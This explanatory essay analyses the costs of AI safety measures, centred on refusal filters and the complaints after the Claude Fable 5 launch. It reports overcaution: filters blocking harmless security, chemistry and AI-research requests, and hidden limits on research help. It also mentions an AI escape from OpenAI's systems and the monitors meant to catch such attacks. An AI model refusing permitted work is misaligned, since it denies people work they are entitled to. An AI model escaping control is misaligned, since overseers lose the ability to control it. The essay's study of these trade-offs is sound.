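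### Why a low refusal rate can still hurt users

At a rate of 0.05%, the filter refuses 500 requests in every million. If one request in a million is dangerous, at least 499 of those 500 refusals are mistaken. Nobody knows how common dangerous requests are, but even if there were 50 in a million and the filter caught all of them, 90% of its refusals would be mistaken.

A filter can be worthwhile despite this. Suppose a false refusal costs the user $2 in lost time, and processing a million requests costs the developer $20,000. The false refusals then cost users about $1,000, and a 1% overhead costs the developer $200. The filter breaks even if it prevents $1,200 of expected harm per million requests, which is not much if the harm is a chemical attack. But users bear five-sixths of the cost, so a developer that considers only its own expenses will count only a sixth of the total.

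The refusals also affect some users much more than others. Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 filters on 1,000 real conversations about chemistry. The main model refused 3.6% of them on its own, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times their rate on ordinary traffic. For a chemist who has 30 such conversations a week, the filters would block about one every week, compared with about one every nine weeks for an ordinary user with the same number of conversations.

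The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes for the same level of protection, so a developer can often reduce the burden on chemists by spending more on computing. A filter with a very low computing overhead isn't necessarily the least burdensome overall. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate filters did.

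### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

These drawbacks became much more visible in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another). When a filter flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reasoned that this was much better for the user than a refusal.

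Anthropic said it had set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% from the earlier paper. If a session has 20 requests and each is equally likely to trigger the filter, a 5% rate per session means about 0.26% per request, roughly five times the earlier rate, though these filters are much broader.

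The average is again a poor measure of the effect on specialists. The day after the launch, TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported a complaint from Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known security researcher, that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to her field, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, told TechCrunch that a request to write secure code was enough to trigger the switch to the older model. He thought the filter was probably matching keywords. Anthropic says its filters are separate AI systems, but a trained filter can also rely too heavily on vocabulary.

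Suiche's example matters because secure code prevents attacks. If a filter makes secure code harder to write, the resulting software is easier to attack, which offsets some of the benefit of hindering attackers.

Anthropic deliberately sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so biologists were affected even when the filter made no mistake. It did this because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. It acknowledged that the broader restriction would hold back useful science. In its own tests, Mythos 5 did well at predicting how genetic changes affect a virus shell used in gene therapy, an ability that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

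AI researchers objected to Fable 5's further limits on helping to develop advanced language models, which Anthropic had decided to apply without telling users. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, accused the company of secretly making the model less intelligent for such work and said that the filters were already interfering with the firm's programming, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told Wired it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

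Futurism reports that within about a day, Anthropic told Wired it would make these limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong trade-off". The correction probably took almost no computing. A hidden limit can do more damage than a refusal, because a researcher who gets a poor answer without knowing why may abandon a good idea, and nobody will count that loss. But visible limits make it easier for an attacker to find out what triggers them.

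The filters also made it harder for outsiders to assess the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the older model. On ProgramBench, a programming test, it passed every task to the older model. A safeguard can therefore reduce the independent evidence people need to judge how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are worth having.

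### What happened after the launch

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after the launch and later restored it. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) connected the shutdown with the dilemma behind the researchers' complaints, that the same tools help attackers and defenders. The suspension burdened users who had built the models into their work far more than an occasional fallback did.

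The filter may have redirected requests to Opus 4.8 more often after Fable 5 returned. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports that a project called BridgeMind reran its programming tests the next day and found that 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind scored these as zeros, and the average debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The drop reflects how often the filter redirected tasks, since Fable 5 never attempted those nine. With only 12 tasks, the true share of such tasks that the filter redirected could have been anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The blog adds that Anthropic had warned that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8.

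Claude Opus 5, a later model, also passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they look like cybersecurity risks, but it does so less often than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from deeplearning.ai. This suggests that part of the original burden came from haste and wasn't needed for protection. The filter may not have become more accurate, though. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, and a model with weaker hacking skills can use a looser filter.

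### Later access and identity checks

Developers can spare some specialists these problems by giving them a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic let existing partners use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, and planned a similar programme that would remove only the biological filters for a small number of biologists. TechCrunch reports that a week before the launch, Anthropic had given hundreds more organisations in 15 countries access to the earlier Mythos model. Everyone else had to wait or use the restricted version.

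Waiting for a model is expensive for people who could have done valuable work with it. If 1,000 laboratories would each save $500 a week by using the model, a 12-week wait would cost them $6 million in total. The developer's accounts would reflect only the lost subscription sales. A fair estimate of the cost of precautions would also exclude limits on access that have nothing to do with safety. For example, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks because it expected more demand than it could serve.

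Such a programme also requires the developer to find out who its users are. Applicants may have to show documents, explain their work and wait for a decision, and the developer then has more personal information to protect. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them are likely to have the most trouble, even if their work is just as useful.

Identity checks can still reduce the total burden. If a security researcher has ten requests blocked each week, at a cost of $2 each, the blocks cost about $1,000 a year. A check that costs $100 in time and paperwork and prevents further blocks would save the researcher about $900 in the first year. Someone blocked only twice a year would lose $4, so the check would not be worthwhile. Checks therefore make sense for people who regularly need the restricted abilities, but not as a requirement for everyone.

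### What the logs keep about users

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers and traffic that reaches the models through other companies' services. Anthropic said it would use the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false refusals, and would not train new models on it. It promised to log each time an employee looked at the data and to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases".

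*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private test questions because of the policy. A log that costs the developer very little could also make the product unusable for a law firm or hospital with strict duties of confidentiality, which would then be left with older models or another company's.

A short retention period limits the damage from a leak. In an earlier example, a log had a 1% chance each year of a leak costing $100 million, which is an expected cost of $1 million a year. If the log held a year of data and the damage is proportional to the amount stored, keeping only 30 days of data would reduce the expected cost to about $82,000 a year. But an attacker could spread an operation over more than 30 days, and the log would then never contain all of it.

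A developer could deal with this by keeping full conversations for 30 days and a much smaller record, such as which account triggered a filter and when, for longer. It could also let employees read only the conversations that an automated system has flagged. The log of who opened the weights doesn't raise these problems because it covers employees and programs rather than customers.

### What developers pay

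Anthropic gave no amount for the "reasonable costs" of its ASL-3 safeguards, so outsiders cannot check whether they were small or just affordable for a company of its size. It also warned that the costs might not stay reasonable at higher safety levels.

Staff may be the largest cost. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each costs the company $500,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is $75 million a year, compared with $2 million for an access log. Some of this spending would have been worthwhile even without any threat of catastrophe, because customers pay for reliable service and want their data kept private. But the total leaves out the value of what the engineers would otherwise have built, which at a fast-growing company could exceed their salaries.

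Pauses in training can cost even more. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and halted its most advanced training again after the 20 September escape. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer. Neither company has published what its pauses cost.

The rental price of the idle computers would overstate the cost if the company used them for something else, such as serving customers. It would understate the cost if the pause delayed a profitable model. Suppose a new model would add $50 million of profit a week and a pause delays it by two weeks. If the model's successor still arrives on its original date, the model has two fewer weeks on sale and the company loses $100 million. If the successor is also two weeks late, the company earns each week's profit two weeks later than planned,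 and the loss depends mainly on what competitors do in the meantime.

### Would early hardening have been cheaper?

One could argue that OpenAI should have improved its security earlier to avoid the pauses. The company ended up paying for much of the security work anyway, so acting sooner would have added only the cost of running the controls for a few more months. If the controls cost $10 million a year to run, having them six months earlier would have cost $5 million, which seems well worth spending to avoid a pause costing $100 million.

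But OpenAI didn't know in advance that there would be a pause. Suppose the controls also cost $15 million to build, so that a developer deciding six months before an incident would have to spend $20 million in total. If a pause would cost $100 million, the controls would have to lower its probability by 20 percentage points, for example from 30% to 10%, to justify the spending. If the developer was sure to need the controls within six months anyway, a reduction of 5 points would be enough.

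These figures leave out the damage to other people. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in, and a worse attack could have harmed many more. Early hardening therefore looks more worthwhile for society than for the developer, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer's finance staff.

It is uncertain whether the controls would have reduced the chance of a pause by enough. OpenAI estimates that its improved monitor would have raised the alarm before the July attack, which is evidence that they would have. But the September escape happened after the company had tightened its security, which is evidence against. Early hardening might have prevented one pause but not the next, or it might have caused a pause itself by revealing problems sooner.

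To settle the question, a developer would need to publish what it knew before the incident, which controls it had considered and rejected, and what each would have cost at the time. Engineers could then rebuild the old environment, add one control at a time and let agents try to escape again. The developer would also need to estimate the net cost of the pause, after subtracting the value of the useful work its staff and computers did during it. Comparisons with companies that hardened their systems early would help, but they would be weak evidence because there are so few companies and models change constantly.

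### Competition

A precaution is more expensive for a developer that adopts it alone. Suppose a company spends $400 million a year serving customers and earns $1 billion in revenue. A filter that adds 1% to the cost of serving them costs $4 million a year. If false refusals drive 1% of customers to a competitor, the company loses another $10 million in revenue. Most of that $10 million is not a loss to society, because the competitor gains it. If every developer used a similar filter, far fewer customers would have a reason to move.

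Attackers can also switch to a rival's model. If a filter stops 80% of misuse on one company's model, but half of the people it stops succeed with a rival's unguarded model, the filter prevents only 40% of the harm. Switching works only if the rival's model is good enough, so a filter on the most capable model prevents the most harm while the company is ahead, and less as others catch up.

Competition between developers doesn't always weaken safeguards. Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own, which makes its own less costly to keep. The Fable 5 complaints suggest that companies may find it harder to agree on broad filters for cybersecurity, because security researchers are valuable customers who use the restricted abilities every day, and a company could attract them by filtering less.

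Published research can also lower the cost for other developers. A developer that reads the two filter papers can skip many failed experiments, though Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect Anthropic's system. The developer would still need people to train the filter and test it by attacking it. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its 2025 bounty programme, a trivial sum for a large company but not for a start-up with five employees.

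### Smaller developers and size limits in law

Running costs such as compute overhead grow with use, so they take a similar share of a small company's budget and a large one's, but set-up costs take a larger share of a small company's. If a filter costs $3 million to build and test, that is 0.3% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion and 30% for one earning $10 million. A company that builds products on someone else's model can often rely on the provider's filters, so the burden is greatest for small companies that train their own models.

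Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller firms some of these costs. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois' SB 315 also has size thresholds. If complying with such a law cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at California's revenue threshold and 10% for a company with $50 million in revenue.

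Size limits spare the companies that can least afford the burden, but a poor developer's model is just as dangerous if it is stolen or misused. A limit based on training compute tracks danger more closely than one based on revenue, though a small developer can avoid some of the expense of training by distilling a stronger model. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its distillation filter, since distillation could spread Fable 5's abilities without its safeguards.

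A sharp revenue limit also gives a company earning $499 million an incentive to stay below it, because selling a little more would bring new duties. Lawmakers could make the duties increase gradually, or require the cheapest ones from every developer of a dangerous model and help small companies with the rest. If several companies paid for a shared filter or red team, they would split the set-up cost that makes these measures so expensive for a small firm.

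### Which measures stay cheap, and for whom

The table gives a rough judgement of each kind of measure that also takes into account costs to users and competitors' reactions. The judgements apply to a developer whose model could do serious damage.

| Measure | Cheap for | Expensive for |
|---|---|---|
| Logging access to weights | Almost everyone, including users | Firms with nobody free to read the log |
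| Keeping users' conversations for 30 days | The developer and most users | Customers with confidential data |
| A narrow filter for weapons | Large developers and most users | Some chemists and biologists, and small developers |
| A broad filter for cybersecurity or biology | The developer, in computing costs | Specialists who use those abilities every day |
| A short staged release | Developers with a lead, and users who can wait | Developers in a close race, and users with urgent work |
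| Basic security hardening | Large developers | Small developers without security staff |
| Advanced hardening or a long pause | Hardly anyone | The developer, and customers waiting for the model |

Access logging is the least burdensome measure because it mostly records the developer's own staff. Smaller companies also have less to review, since a firm where five people can open the weights produces few log entries. The narrow filter is the next least burdensome. Its compute overhead fell so much between 2025 and 2026 that the remaining burden is mostly false refusals, which a developer can reduce by exempting people whose identity and work it has checked.

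The burden of Fable 5's broad filters is small only in comparison with a very large possible harm. A model that can find flaws in major operating systems may well pose such a harm, and a small burden per session may be worth accepting to prevent it. But a security researcher whose tool stops working is not helped by the other 95% of sessions being unaffected. Developers could make this burden easier to judge by publishing refusal and fallback rates for each field, as Sharma and colleagues did for chemistry.
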